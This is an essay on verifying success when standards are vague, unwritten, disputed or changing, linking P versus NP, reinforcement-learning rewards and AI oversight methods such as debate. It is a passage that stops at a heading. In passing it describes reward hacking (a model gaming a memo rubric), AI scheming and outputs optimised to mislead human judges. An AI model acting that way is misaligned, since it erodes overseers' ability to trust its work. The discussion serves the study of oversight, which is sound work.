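# Verifying success when the standard is vague, disputed or partly unwritten

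## What is meant by saying that checking is easier than finding?

Some answers take a long time to find but almost no time to check. Filling in a sudoku may take an hour, but checking the rows, columns and boxes of the finished grid takes about a minute. Computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems require, makes this observation precise. In recent years, people have also used it to argue that if checking is easy, humans can supervise AI systems that are better at the work than they are, because a supervisor only has to recognise a good answer. But a policy brief or a school curriculum reform doesn't have a complete set of rules fixed in advance, as sudoku does, and experts may disagree about whether it succeeded.

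"Checking is easier than finding" means that verification takes less work than generation under a particular acceptance criterion. *Generation* is producing a candidate answer, and *verification* is deciding whether a given candidate is acceptable. The *acceptance criterion* is the rule or judgment that determines whether a candidate counts as a success (logicians call it the success predicate). Whether the claim is true can depend on the criterion. Anyone can check in an afternoon that a website's pages load and its buttons work, but checking that no attacker can break in may well take longer than writing the site did.

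### The exact version

Complexity theorists usually work with yes-or-no questions. A problem belongs to the class P if some algorithm answers it in polynomial time, which means within a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the length of the input. The class NP concerns checking instead. Cook (2022), in *The P versus NP Problem*, the official description of a question for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars, defines NP through a checking relation. Write x for the instance (the particular question someone wants answered), w for a proposed piece of evidence, and R(x, w) for a test that comes out true or false. A problem is in NP if there are a polynomial-time test R and a fixed exponent k such that, for every x:

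x is a yes-instance ⇔ there is some w, of length at most |x|ᵏ, for which R(x, w) is true.

The evidence w is called a *certificate*. R is the same for every instance and is fixed before anyone sees a certificate. Two people who run R on the same instance and certificate get the same result.

A standard example is the subset sum problem, which is to determine whether some of a given set of numbers add up to a target. If the numbers are {3, 34, 4, 12, 5, 2} and the target is 9, the subset {4, 5} is a certificate, and one addition confirms it. (So is {3, 4, 2}; a certificate need not be unique.) A blind search has 2⁶ = 64 subsets to cover, because each number is either in or out, and that takes a few minutes with a pencil. With sixty numbers there are 2⁶⁰ subsets, about 10¹⁸, and a computer testing a billion per second would need some 36 years to test them all. Checking a proposed subset would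 still take at most 59 additions.

Comparing checking with blind search exaggerates the gap between checking and finding. A faster method splits the sixty numbers into two halves, lists the roughly one billion subset sums of each half, sorts both lists and looks for a pair, one from each list, that adds up to the target. An ordinary server can do this. Checking should be compared with the best possible search, but nobody knows how fast that is.

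The cheap check also works in only one direction. Change the target to 13 and no subset reaches it. One can see why with a little thought: 34 is too big, a subset with 12 in it would need a further 1, and the four numbers left over add up to 14, so one would have to drop exactly 1 from them. The argument is short because the list is short. For long lists there is no known general way to give a short, quickly checkable proof that the answer is no, and theorists doubt that one exists, Cook reports, for this or any other NP-complete problem. (NP-complete problems, subset sum among them, are the ones for which a polynomial-time algorithm would yield one for everything in NP.)

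"No better answer exists" is a claim of this negative kind. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a famous travelling-salesman computation. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden, 855,597 units long on a mathematical map. Anyone with the data could check the length by adding up the distances. Proving that no shorter tour existed took until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on a single computer. A client who had asked for any tour under 860,000 units could therefore have verified the result at once, while one who had asked for the shortest tour would have had to wait fourteen months to verify the same route.

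### Limits that hold even when the criterion is exact

P ≠ NP is the conjecture that some problems in NP have no polynomial-time solution. Nobody has proved it, but most complexity theorists believe it, largely because programmers and engineers with strong commercial motives have spent decades looking for fast algorithms for NP-complete problems and have found none. If P = NP, the search problem behind every NP question would also have a polynomial-time algorithm, and the asymmetry between checking and finding would disappear, at least in this formal sense.

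The conjecture that P ≠ NP was still open in late November 2026, when Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence in it at 96%. He had lowered his figure from 97% to 95% after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem about satisfying a list of logical conditions, takes exponential time. He raised it to 96% after both companies released proofs of an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Eurasia Review calls these results claims, but agrees that neither settles whether P ≠ NP. If the 3-SAT result stands, the worst cases of search are easier than most people in the field had assumed, though they may still take more than polynomial time.

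Deciding whether an answer exists can be easier than finding it, a difference that the slogan "checking is easier than finding" tends to blur. For example, a divisor is an easily checked certificate that a number is composite. For a long time, nobody knew a polynomial-time way to decide whether a number was composite without being given a divisor. Mathematicians eventually found a way, which closed the gap between checking and deciding for this problem. Finding the divisor still seems hard, and much of the encryption on the internet depends on that difficulty.

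A proof that P ≠ NP would support a weaker conclusion than people often draw from it. NP contains, by definition, only problems whose yes answers are easy to check, so the proof would show that some of those problems are hard to solve. It would not show how many of the tasks people want done are in NP.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth gives an example of a task where checking is harder than finding. The task is to write a program that halts, meaning one that eventually stops instead of running forever. Finding one is trivial, since a program that prints one word and stops will do. But no verifier can judge every candidate correctly, because the candidate can be any program and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it halts.

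A sensible reply is that a customer who wants a program that halts does not have to accept arbitrary programs. The customer can send back any program that does not clearly halt and ask for a simpler one, or can ask the programmer to state how many steps the program takes and then run it for that many. (Cook makes the corresponding formal point that halting has a computable checking relation, but with no bound on how long the check may take.) This seems right as an account of ordinary delegation, but it changes the criterion to programs that halt *and visibly do so*. The change does little harm if it only turns away some good programs. It does more harm if a program can look as though it halts when it doesn't, and more still if the programmer is searching for programs that pass inspection. Defenders of the reply answer that a third party could then point out the trick, and that a trick is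 easy to see once someone has pointed it out. How often this works is an empirical question that the halting theorem does not settle.

An exact check can also test the wrong thing. Many of the mathematical proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 came with versions in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. Aaronson regards this as certification well beyond what journals normally demand, and has little patience left for people who deny that the proofs are real. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, is less worried about bugs in Lean than about the translation into it. Whoever writes the theorem in Lean may write it wrongly, and the computer will then confirm a different theorem from the one intended. The two positions are compatible, because Lean checks the inferences while human readers must still check that the formal statement matches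 what mathematicians meant. In mathematics that task is usually small, since a statement is much shorter than its proof, but it grows wherever the hard part is saying what one wants.

### From complexity theory to training AI

Cook connects NP to creative work. A practical algorithm for an NP-complete problem would let computers find a formal proof of any theorem that has a reasonably short one, since formal proofs are easy to recognise. He adds that much the same would apply to designing aircraft wings or composing music, to the extent that someone could supply an efficient algorithm for recognising a good result. Even unlimited search power is of no use without a criterion for accepting a result.

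Machine learning has since supplied a good deal of search power, though nothing like a general solution to NP-complete problems. In *reinforcement learning* a model produces outputs, a program or a person gives each output a score (the *reward*), and training adjusts the model so that high-scoring kinds of output become more likely. The reward is an acceptance criterion in numerical form. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, draws the practical consequence: whoever can verify solutions to a task can build a reinforcement-learning environment for it. Wei, an AI researcher, states this as the "verifier's law". The easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability down into five conditions:

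1. Objective truth: everyone agrees what good solutions are.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: the verifier can check many solutions at the same time.
4. Low noise: the result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. Continuous reward: the verifier can rank many solutions to one problem by how good they are, instead of only passing or failing them.

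His main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best. One problem it worked on was to find the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of side one. This problem meets all five conditions, and the system can keep guessing and measuring until the computing budget runs out.

Wei accepts that some tasks are harder to check than to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years. He also notes that preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a thorough set of test cases removes the need to read a program line by line. Much of the effort to train AI on less clearly defined tasks is preparation of this sort, in which someone writes down in advance what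 a good answer should contain.

The verifier's law is a rule of thumb, not a theorem. Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks (standard test sets) proposed so far. He also observes that a benchmark that failed the first four conditions would have been unlikely to become popular. The track record therefore comes from tasks that researchers selected partly because they could check them, and the caveat about NP applies here too. The record is decent evidence about checkable tasks but rather weak evidence about other tasks.

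The first condition is labelled "objective truth" but explained as everyone agreeing, which is different, because people can agree on something false or dispute something true. The difference doesn't arise with hexagons, but it does with a plan to revive a town's high street, where the standard may be vague, partly unwritten, disputed or liable to change before the results are in. Such a task fails the first condition even if solutions can be checked quickly and at scale.

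Oversight also relies on checking being easier than finding, but it needs checks to be reliable in individual cases. A training signal can be wrong fairly often and still improve a model, as long as it is right on average and its errors don't all lean the same way. A supervisor deciding whether to act on one answer from a more capable system can't rely on errors averaging out. Whether human judgment is good enough for that decision when no exact criterion exists is a separate question from whether P equals NP.

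### The vocabulary of scoring

Suppose a city wants memos on whether to close a branch library. Writing them is a *fuzzy task*, one without clear evaluation criteria, on which reasonable experts may disagree. To train a model to write such memos, someone has to score their quality numerically. One way is to use a *checklist*, or rubric, which lists explicit criteria, usually with weights, such as two points for stating the annual cost and one for naming an alternative site. The scorer is often an *AI judge*, a language model that scores the outputs of other models. It may work through a checklist or judge the memo as a whole, which is called *holistic judging*.

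Either way, the resulting score is a *proxy*, the measured quantity that training optimises in place of what the city wants. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly a process searches for outputs that score well. Thousands of rounds of reinforcement learning apply much more of it than choosing the better of two drafts. Wei remarks that in the history of deep learning virtually anything measurable has turned out to be optimisable. But *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, says that a measure tends to become a worse measure of what it stood for once people or systems start aiming at it.

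*Reward hacking* means raising the optimised score while moving away from the intended goal. In the library case, a model might learn to name an alternative site in every memo because naming one earns the point, even when the site is unsuitable, such as a car park. The score alone would not reveal this. Evaluators can sometimes detect it with *held-out criteria*, which they apply to a system but never use to train it. For example, the city could ask a few librarians whether they would move the books to the sites in the memos, and keep their answers out of the training.

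## What is missing when the standard of success is vague, unwritten, disputed or changing?

We can't ask whether a task is in NP until someone writes down the relation R(x, w) that separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones. *Longtermism and Computational Complexity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a standard definition of a problem as a pair (X, f), where X is a set of inputs and f assigns Yes or No to each. Without f, there is no computational problem, so we can't ask whether checking an answer is easier than finding one.

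### The refrigerator argument

Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, argues that people are generally bad at checking what others make for them, so delegating safety research to AI will usually go badly. In the comments, a reader asks whether he expects advanced AI to solve problems outside NP. Wentworth answers that most real-world problems are outside NP, and gives shopping for a fridge as his first example.

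He wants the fridge that is best by his own long-term values. To pose this as an NP problem, he would need a boolean circuit, a formal yes-or-no test, that accepts a fridge only if it is the best one by those values. He has no idea how to write one, even if it could contain a simulation of him down to the quantum level, because his long-term values differ from both what he says he values and what his choices reveal. A mathematical proof that one fridge is the best wouldn't help him either, because it would have to start from assumptions about his values, and he couldn't tell whether those assumptions were right.

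Another commenter accepts that fridge shopping isn't known to be in NP but objects to the implied reason, which is that the task is too hard. The commenter compares it with #SAT, the problem of counting how many ways of setting the variables in a logical formula make the formula true. Theorists believe that even checking a claimed count is hard. Still, you can get the right count by trying every setting and keeping a tally, although this takes exponential time. Nobody can describe even a slow method for finding the best fridge by Wentworth's long-term values, however long it could run. The difficulty is entirely in writing a function that scores each fridge by those values. If someone wrote one that was quick to compute, a program could easily score every fridge in the shop and pick the highest.

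This correction seems right, and it counts against both sides of the argument about supervising AI. Only evidence about people can settle whether they can recognise a good fridge, or a good policy, when they see one. One side therefore can't use P ≠ NP as a reason to think that they can, and the other can't use the fact that fridge shopping isn't in NP as a reason to think that they can't.

Other commenters point out that they can tell that a chair is comfortable, a bottle is watertight and a pepper grinder grinds pepper, though they couldn't make any of these things. Wentworth agrees that every product has some properties that are easy to check and easy to get someone else to supply, but he says these rarely include every property that matters. He has often sat at a desk whose chair and screen left his neck at an awkward angle, and noticed only when his neck was sore hours later. So checking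 is still easier than making for whatever part of the standard the buyer can state and test. How useful that is depends on what the rest of the standard contains.

### Two invented job-training programmes

The following example is invented. A labour ministry wants to fund whichever of two programmes is "more successful at getting people into good work". Programme A gives six weeks of interview practice and then places people with local employers. Programme B is a nine-month technical course. Researchers assign 3,000 unemployed people by lot, 1,000 to each programme and 1,000 to neither, and obtain these results:

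| Measure | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| In work 90 days after the programme ends | 68% | 55% |
| Average yearly earnings after three years | £19,500 | £23,000 |
| Effect on yearly earnings of the poorest tenth of entrants, compared with similar people in neither programme | +£1,100 | −£400 |

A is ahead on early employment and on the effect on the worst-off, while B is ahead on average earnings. B's poorest entrants lost ground because many dropped out after months without pay. Everyone at the ministry accepts these figures. If the ministry had named one of the three measures in advance, a clerk could pick the winner. But it asked for success at getting people into good work, and that phrase can fail as an acceptance criterion in four ways.

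### Vagueness

A word is *vague* when it has borderline cases, in which a competent speaker who knows all the relevant facts still can't say whether the word applies. "In work" applies to someone who works forty hours a week and not to someone who works none, but a man who drives a van for six hours a week is a borderline case. R has to return true or false for every candidate, but it has no definite value for cases like his. Two careful auditors may count him differently without either making a mistake, and observing him for another month won't settle the matter.

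Most verdicts hold even when the standard is vague. On the 90-day measure, A leads B by 680 people to 550. If a hostile auditor removed 60 borderline workers from A's total and added 60 to B's, A would still lead by 620 to 610. Vagueness is a problem when the totals are close or most of the cases are borderline.

The ministry could also remove the vagueness by ruling that "in work" means at least sixteen hours a week. That makes the test exact but changes what it measures. A person who works fifteen hours is hardly worse off than one who works sixteen, but only the second would count as a success.

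### Unwritten content

Suppose most of programme A's placements end in the week the employer's hiring subsidy runs out, on day 91. An experienced employment adviser would say at once that these were not the jobs the ministry had in mind. But nobody wrote that down, so an auditor who has only the written definition will count them all as successes. An unwritten standard can therefore let a bad candidate pass every written test. People also leave exceptions unwritten, which can make a good candidate fail.

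Interviewing the adviser and writing down whatever she would object to helps, but the philosopher Friedrich Waismann gave a reason to think that nobody could ever finish the job. In "Verifiability" (1945) he asked whether we should still call a creature a cat if it looks and behaves like one but then grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. The rules for using the word don't settle the question, because nobody made them with such a creature in mind. Waismann used the term *open texture* for the possibility that a new kind of case will turn up for which there is no rule. He distinguished this from vagueness, which tighter rules can cure in the cases people know about, and he thought that open texture affects even a word as well defined as "gold". The sixteen-hour rule has it too, since an agency might pay someone to be on call for sixteen hours a week and never ring them.

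H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law in *The Concept of Law* (1961). His example is a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. It plainly excludes cars, but it's unclear whether it excludes a child's electric toy car. Hart thought rules leave such gaps because their makers can't foresee every combination of facts, and because the makers' aims are unsettled for the cases they didn't foresee. Until the toy car arrived, nobody had decided how much of the park's quiet to give up for the pleasure of the children driving it. The official who rules on it has to choose, because the rule doesn't settle the question. Most cases, though, fall within the settled core of a rule's meaning, where officials can simply apply it.

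In the subsidised-jobs case, the adviser already had her objection before anyone asked, so a verifier who missed it lacked information that someone else could have supplied. In the toy-car case, no such information existed, so whoever gives the verdict is partly making the standard, and people can fairly ask who gave that person the authority.

### Dispute

Suppose now that the ministry has closed every gap it can find, but two officials who have read the same table still disagree. One thinks a training programme succeeds if it raises average earnings, so prefers B. The other thinks it must at least not harm the people who started with least, so prefers A. This is a contested standard, one that informed people disagree about even when they have the same facts.

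The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in "Essentially Contested Concepts" (1956) that some disputes of this kind never end. His examples included disputes over art, democracy and social justice. Gallie observed that calling something democratic or just is usually praise, and that what is praised has several parts, which people can reasonably weigh differently. Such concepts also stay open to revision as circumstances change, and each side knows that others contest its use of them. These features could also be present when people are merely using one word for two things, so Gallie added two conditions for a real dispute. The rivals must all look back to a shared exemplar whose authority they accept, and their competition must plausibly help to sustain its achievement.

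When a standard is disputed, a verifier has too many relations to check against. R₁ may be based on average earnings and R₂ on the poorest entrants, and both may be exact. An auditor can apply both correctly and report that B wins under R₁ and loses under R₂. More careful checking only makes both verdicts firmer. Under vagueness, the auditors were unsure about borderline cases such as the van driver, whereas here the officials disagree about the central case and neither is in doubt. Whether anyone can combine their verdicts is a separate problem.

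"Successful job training" probably isn't essentially contested in Gallie's full sense, since there is no revered original programme that every ministry claims to follow. But a verifier can have trouble even when a concept doesn't meet all of Gallie's conditions. His thesis is that no argument could ever settle certain disputes, whereas the ministry has a problem even if this dispute is only unsettled by the date it must choose.

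### Change over time

Unlike R in complexity theory, the ministry's standard may change during the three years it takes for the earnings data to arrive. Suppose that by then the public has come to regard leaving a job to care for a sick parent as a good outcome. Some of B's failures would then count as successes, although nothing about those people's lives has changed.

A change in the standard differs from a change in the facts. If a factory closes and B's graduates lose their jobs, the verdict changes because the facts did, and the old criterion is still sound. When the standard itself changes, the same facts lead to a different verdict, so anyone who approves a long-lived project today is also guessing how people will judge it later. The ministry can make its criterion exact again by dating it ("successful by the definition in force when the trial began"), but it still has to decide which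 date's definition should count.

It also matters whether R was fixed before anyone saw w, because someone who can alter R afterwards can make any candidate pass. Such changes can be honest, since evaluators often work out what they want only by reading the outputs. But if they adjust R to fit an answer, the fact that the answer passes is weak evidence that it is good.

### When the question is unfinished too

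The refrigerator shopper at least knows his options. In "Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning" (1973), Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, described a worse situation. They contrasted "tame" problems, such as a chess problem or the analysis of a chemical compound, with the "wicked" problems of social policy, and listed ten features of the wicked ones. Several of these features correspond closely to gaps in the definition of NP.

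A wicked problem has no definitive formulation, so even x, the instance, is missing. Rittel and Webber give the example of poverty. It may be a matter of low income, which might come from a weak economy or from a lack of skills, and the lack of skills might come from problems in the schools. Each way of stating the problem implies a remedy, so planners can't finish stating it before they start solving it. The invented ministry has this difficulty too. If people in the district are out of work because no bus reaches the industrial estate, it was a mistake to compare A with B at all.

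There is also no complete list of permissible solutions from which w could come. Solutions are good or bad rather than true or false, and Rittel and Webber held that no immediate or ultimate test of them exists. A policy's effects spread for years, and later effects can outweigh the early benefits. Planners also lack a stopping rule. A chess player knows when the problem is solved, but planners stop when they run out of money, time or patience.

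Some things in planning can still be tested. Engineers can check that a proposed motorway bridge will carry its load, even if people in the city disagree about whether to build the motorway. One of the ten features on the list is also of a different sort. Every attempt is a "one-shot operation", because a city can't build a motorway to see how it works and then remove it at no cost. That makes evidence hard to get, but it doesn't mean that there is no criterion for success.

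### Slow and expensive checks

A useful test is whether unlimited time, money and access to the facts would settle the matter. They would be enough to establish which programme produces higher average earnings after three years, so that check is merely slow. Proving that the Swedish tour was the shortest was also slow, but it was always clear what counted as the shortest tour.

By this test, most of Wentworth's further examples don't belong with the fridge, although he gives them all as problems outside NP. In one, a hundred workers each make one part of an expensive product that fails if any part is faulty. The launch fails, and the worker who built the backup yellow connector widget can't tell whether he did his job properly. Finding out would be a large project, but an investigator with unlimited resources could presumably do it. In another, Wentworth reads a biology paper about inflammation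 after skull surgery. He can look for signs of manipulated statistics, but it would take more experiments to show whether the result is basically correct, because one paper doesn't contain enough information.

In Wentworth's example, a contractor sends back a large chunk of C code. Whether the code has a security hole may be a definite question, though one that takes a lot of work to answer. Whether the code does what the customer wants is harder to pin down, since the customer would have to say exactly what that is. Wentworth thinks that expressing it in a language for formal verification takes at least as much work as writing the code, assuming the customer understands what he wants well enough to express it at all.

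The distinction matters when deciding what to do next, because better instruments, more auditors and more computing power can make a slow check faster but can't settle how much weight the ministry should give the poorest entrants. The two difficulties often occur together, and one can cause the other. To judge Wei's diet of bison and broccoli, people would have to wait for the results and also agree whether a "beneficial" diet is one that makes them thinner, helps them live longer or leaves them satisfied with their meals. A longer wait would also give them more time to change their minds about what counts as beneficial.

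### Fuzzy tasks that people judge well, and ones they judge badly

A task without a written criterion isn't necessarily hard to check. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute make this point in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a paper on whether AI systems could take over AI safety research. They follow the alignment researcher Jan Leike in placing research tasks on a spectrum from *crisp* to *fuzzy*. Crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result or coding an experiment, have clear evaluation criteria, and experts reliably agree on the correct answers. Fuzzy tasks, such as writing the city's library memos, lack clear criteria, and experts may not reliably agree on the answers.

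Bowkis and colleagues' examples of fuzzy tasks include working out what a research paper implies and identifying objects in images. Nobody can write down exactly which patterns of coloured dots are pictures of a bus, yet people can nearly always tell whether a photograph has a bus in it. Bowkis and colleagues call such tasks easy to supervise, and they include ordinary writing because human feedback on it is reliable enough to train a model. Their description of fuzziness combines being unwritten with being disputed, but a standard can be one without the other, since the standard for a bus is almost entirely unwritten and hardly anyone disputes it.

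Other fuzzy tasks are *hard to supervise*, meaning that people make systematic errors when judging whether an output is correct. The paper gives the historical example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it without good evidence, and gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905. Repeated testing eventually corrected the error. Bowkis and colleagues expect such correction to work well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in a field like psychology.

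They also describe a case in which every part may be sound but the overall judgment is wrong. Suppose ten papers each give evidence that a new AI system is not *scheming*, that is, secretly and strategically pursuing a goal of its own. If all ten rest on one theory of how such systems behave, they may all fail together, and a reader who treats them as independent will underestimate the risk. Judging how much the papers depend on one another is itself a fuzzy task, and people do it badly.

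Human judgment can be "systematically flawed" only if there is a correct answer. There was a correct answer about whether the aether existed, and there is one about whether an AI system is scheming, even if nobody can yet find it out. Some of the ministry's questions have correct answers too. Employment advisers can probably sort nearly everyone into "in work" and "not in work" without a written rule. Forecasts of three-year earnings from the 90-day figures can also be right or wrong, and officials may well be bad at making them. But when one official puts average earnings first and the other puts the poorest entrants first, neither has misjudged a fact, and no one can say which of them judges badly without first choosing a standard.

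## Can human judgment stand in for an exact criterion?

Editors, employers and voters routinely accept and reject things without a written rule. If their verdicts are reliable, checking an answer could still be easier than finding one, even when nobody can write down R. The best argument for this view comes from ordinary experience of delegating work and doesn't depend on P ≠ NP.

### The everyday evidence

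Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks that checking work is far easier than producing it in virtually every field of research and development. He says that a mediocre theorist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with one, even in areas that nobody has formalised yet. In his other examples, physicists can confirm that quantum mechanics explains the known results much more easily than they could have invented it, and engineers can test a new graphics chip much more easily than they can build one. He thinks the same is true of philosophy papers and forecasts, especially if the producer has to supply a convincing justification, though he knows that other people's intuitions about such fuzzy work differ.

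Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, uses examples from sport and shopping to argue that judging a result is easier than producing it. Spectators can see who is playing well without being able to play that well themselves, and if they couldn't, there would be no professional athletes. People can also work out which smartphone they prefer without being able to build one. He admits some exceptions. Signing your name, for example, is easier than telling whether a scribble is your signature. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* he called the claim a very general principle that holds across many domains, but he told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that it holds "for a lot of tasks that we care about". The narrower claim is easier to defend, but using it requires finding out whether it holds for the task at hand.

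Leike also argues that if a good research idea were as hard to evaluate as to produce, whoever had it couldn't convince anyone, and other researchers would each have to come up with it themselves. Ideas do spread, so researchers must be able to evaluate some of them. But bad ideas spread too, and mathematicians accepted for eleven years Alfred Kempe's flawed proof that four colours are enough for any map, before one of them found the mistake.

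In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth objects that buyers don't know what to pay attention to. He thinks that if he picked a random object in his house and researched it in depth, he would usually find that it made his life worse in some way he hadn't noticed and would gladly have paid to avoid. Makers have little reason to fix such faults, because they don't affect what people buy. A commenter replies that this shows only that checking is hard, not that it is harder than making the object. On this view, a hidden fault in a fridge would support the stronger claim only if Wentworth could build a better fridge more easily than he could notice the fault.

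Both points are sound. Checking can be easier than making, which explains why people delegate so much, without being good enough for them to safely rely on what they get back. Wentworth adds that a single property they can't verify can be enough to make that reliance unsafe. If people's survival depends on such a property of an AI system, such as whether it is deceiving them, being able to verify the rest doesn't help much.

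### Judging social outcomes

Some participants in the online debate about AI alignment extend the claim to society as a whole, arguing that people can tell whether a situation suits their values much more easily and reliably than they can create one that does. Far more people criticise social outcomes than produce better ones. Reformers who see clearly that a norm is bad therefore wrongly assume that creating a better one will be just as easy.

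This is partly right, since a tenant can tell that her rent is too high without knowing how to lower rents across a city. But the number of critics only shows that criticism is easy, and the critics may still be wrong. Another participant objects that judging an outcome is different from judging *in advance* whether an action will have a good outcome. An AI system might hand over a million lines of code and promise that running it will produce a cure for cancer and do no harm. Everyone would recognise the cure if it came, but they would first have to decide whether to run the code. A commenter on Wentworth's post lists technologies, including zeppelins and hydrogenated vegetable oil, whose faults became clear only after people had built and sold them, sometimes decades later.

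A tenant whose rent falls after a new housing policy can judge that outcome, but she can't tell from it whether the policy was a success, because she can't see what her rent would have been otherwise. Leike has a similar doubt about economic policy. He says he doesn't know whether we have a good system for working out which policies are good.

Judging work can also be easier than doing it at one level of a project but not at the next. A programmer in the same debate says he can review a colleague's finished feature much faster than he could write it, but often can't tell whether it was the right feature to build unless he knows the plan for the whole project. To be confident in that plan, he would rather run the project himself. A few months after release, he can tell whether the feature was worth building from what users do.

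The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in a 2025 essay on whether AI could automate alignment research, offers an explanation for this unevenness. He thinks people have a fairly strong record of evaluating ordinary empirical science, which has made clear progress that most recognised experts agree on, even though reviewers have no formula for an interesting experiment or a sound interpretation of its results. He credits experiments, which let people test an interpretation against its predictions, and formal methods such as mathematics. Evaluation seems weaker to him where researchers have less of either. Neuroscientists have limited access to the brain, and economists often can't run controlled experiments. In philosophy, futurism and certain political debates, people reach views by thinking and arguing but never get to see the answer. He rates the record there as pretty weak, though he thinks human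 thought still provides some signal.

If Carlsmith is right, unwritten judgment works best where outcomes regularly reveal its errors. The labour ministry's officials could get better at forecasting earnings, since after three years they would find out how far off they were. They would never get such feedback on their views about how much weight the poorest entrants should have.

### Judgment as an oracle

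Complexity theorists have a way to reason about a source of answers without describing how it works. They give a machine access to an *oracle*, a black box that answers any query of a certain kind in a single step. Let H be a human judge, and replace the test R(x, w) with Rᴴ(x, w), a test that may put questions to H along the way. The definition of NP then carries over almost word for word:

x is a yes-instance ⇔ there is some short w for which Rᴴ(x, w) is true.

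For the library memos, a program could find the sentence that names an alternative site, and H could say whether the site would do. Nobody has to write down what makes a site suitable. But the formula means something definite only if H's answers meet some conditions:

- They must be *determinate*: each query has an answer, or at least a fixed probability of each answer.
- They must be *stable*: H would answer nearly the same way next month, or if someone reworded the question.
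- They must be *affordable*: the verifier can pay for as many answers as the test needs.
- They must be *independent*: the party being judged can change an answer only by doing better work.

Research on *debate* uses this model. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in "AI safety via debate" (2018). Two AI systems take opposite sides of a question and make short statements in turn, and a human decides who won. In their formal version, a polynomial-time judge who could settle only NP questions without a debate can settle any question in PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and most theorists believe it is much larger than NP. The gain comes from the exchange of moves. To show that a chess position is won, a player would have to answer every defence, and there are far too many to check.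 In a debate, the opponent picks the defence it considers best, and the judge follows only that line.

Human judges don't always give the same answer, so Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), model human judgment as a *stochastic* oracle, which answers yes or no with some probability. The debaters go through a long calculation step by step, and the judge consults the oracle about only a small part of it. The difficulty is that tiny differences in the oracle's answers can add up over a long calculation. To control this, the authors require the calculation to be *K-Lipschitz*. Suppose another oracle O′ replaces the oracle O, and let d be the largest difference between them in the probability of a yes to any single query. Then the probability that the whole calculation ends in yes may change by at most K times d:

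|Pr[Mᴼ(x) = yes] − Pr[Mᴼ′(x) = yes]| ≤ K · d.

Suppose a procedure asks 1,000 questions and accepts a plan only if every answer is yes. A judge who always says yes will accept the plan. A judge who says yes to each question with probability 99.9% will accept it with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A difference of 0.1 percentage points on each question becomes a difference of 63 points in the chance of acceptance, so K is at least 630. If the procedure instead used the answer to one question picked at random, the two judges' chances of accepting the plan would differ by only 0.1 points, and K would be 1.

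Stability also affects how many human judgments are needed. Estimating a probability to within 1/K takes on the order of K² repeated queries, or about a million if K is 1,000, and a person can't give a million fresh answers to one question. Debate can therefore save a great deal of human judgment when the verdict isn't too sensitive to small errors, but much less when the verdict depends on a long chain of judgments.

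The mathematical results assume that human judgment behaves like such an oracle, which mathematics can't establish. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the debaters and the judge access to one fixed oracle, so the debaters can't alter its answers. Real debaters talk to the person whose answers they need, so they might influence those answers. Carlsmith also doubts that a large team of ordinary online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if they split the task into small pieces and listened to AI systems debate it.

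### How the four defects fare

Unwritten content is the smallest problem for the oracle model. The employment adviser who objects to jobs that end on day 91 can serve as H without writing her standard down, just as people can sort photographs of buses without defining a bus. But she has to notice that the jobs ended when the subsidies did. If the file doesn't show the dates and she doesn't think to ask for them, her answers can be determinate, stable and easy to get, and still leave out the most important consideration. Experts are useful partly because they know what to ask. Someone who can't program can see that an app works, but probably won't ask whether another programmer could modify it later.

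Leike describes a way to measure how well judges notice faults when there is no written standard. Experimenters add a subtle flaw to a real answer, then show evaluators either the original or the flawed version, chosen at random, and ask them to look for the flaw. The experimenters don't have to define a good answer, because they know that their change made this one worse. In an experiment of this kind on summaries of texts, people found more flaws when they had critiques written by an AI model. The method only tests for the kinds of flaw that someone thought of planting, so it can't reveal a consideration that everyone has missed.

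Hart's toy car is a harder case, because H has no answer until an official decides it. If later officials follow that decision, the answers are determinate from then on.

When a standard is contested, there are at least two oracles, such as the two officials who disagree about the programmes. Asking an official chosen at random combines them into one stochastic oracle, but its answers describe the officials' preferences. If 60% of the ministry's officials prefer programme A, this oracle answers "A" with a fixed probability of 0.6, which more queries will estimate more precisely. A new minister could change that probability by appointing different officials, without changing either programme.

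Changing standards violate stability. If public opinion has moved on its own, the ministry can at least specify the date its criterion applies to. The problem is worse if programme A's own advertising has persuaded people that getting a job quickly is what matters, because their answers are then no longer independent of the party being judged. The everyday evidence gives little reassurance about this problem. As Carlsmith observes, people who evaluate a colleague's research often have good evidence that the colleague was honestly trying to do it well, which may be harder to get about an AI system. There is also experimental evidence that outputs optimised to please judges can mislead them.

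### The sand pile

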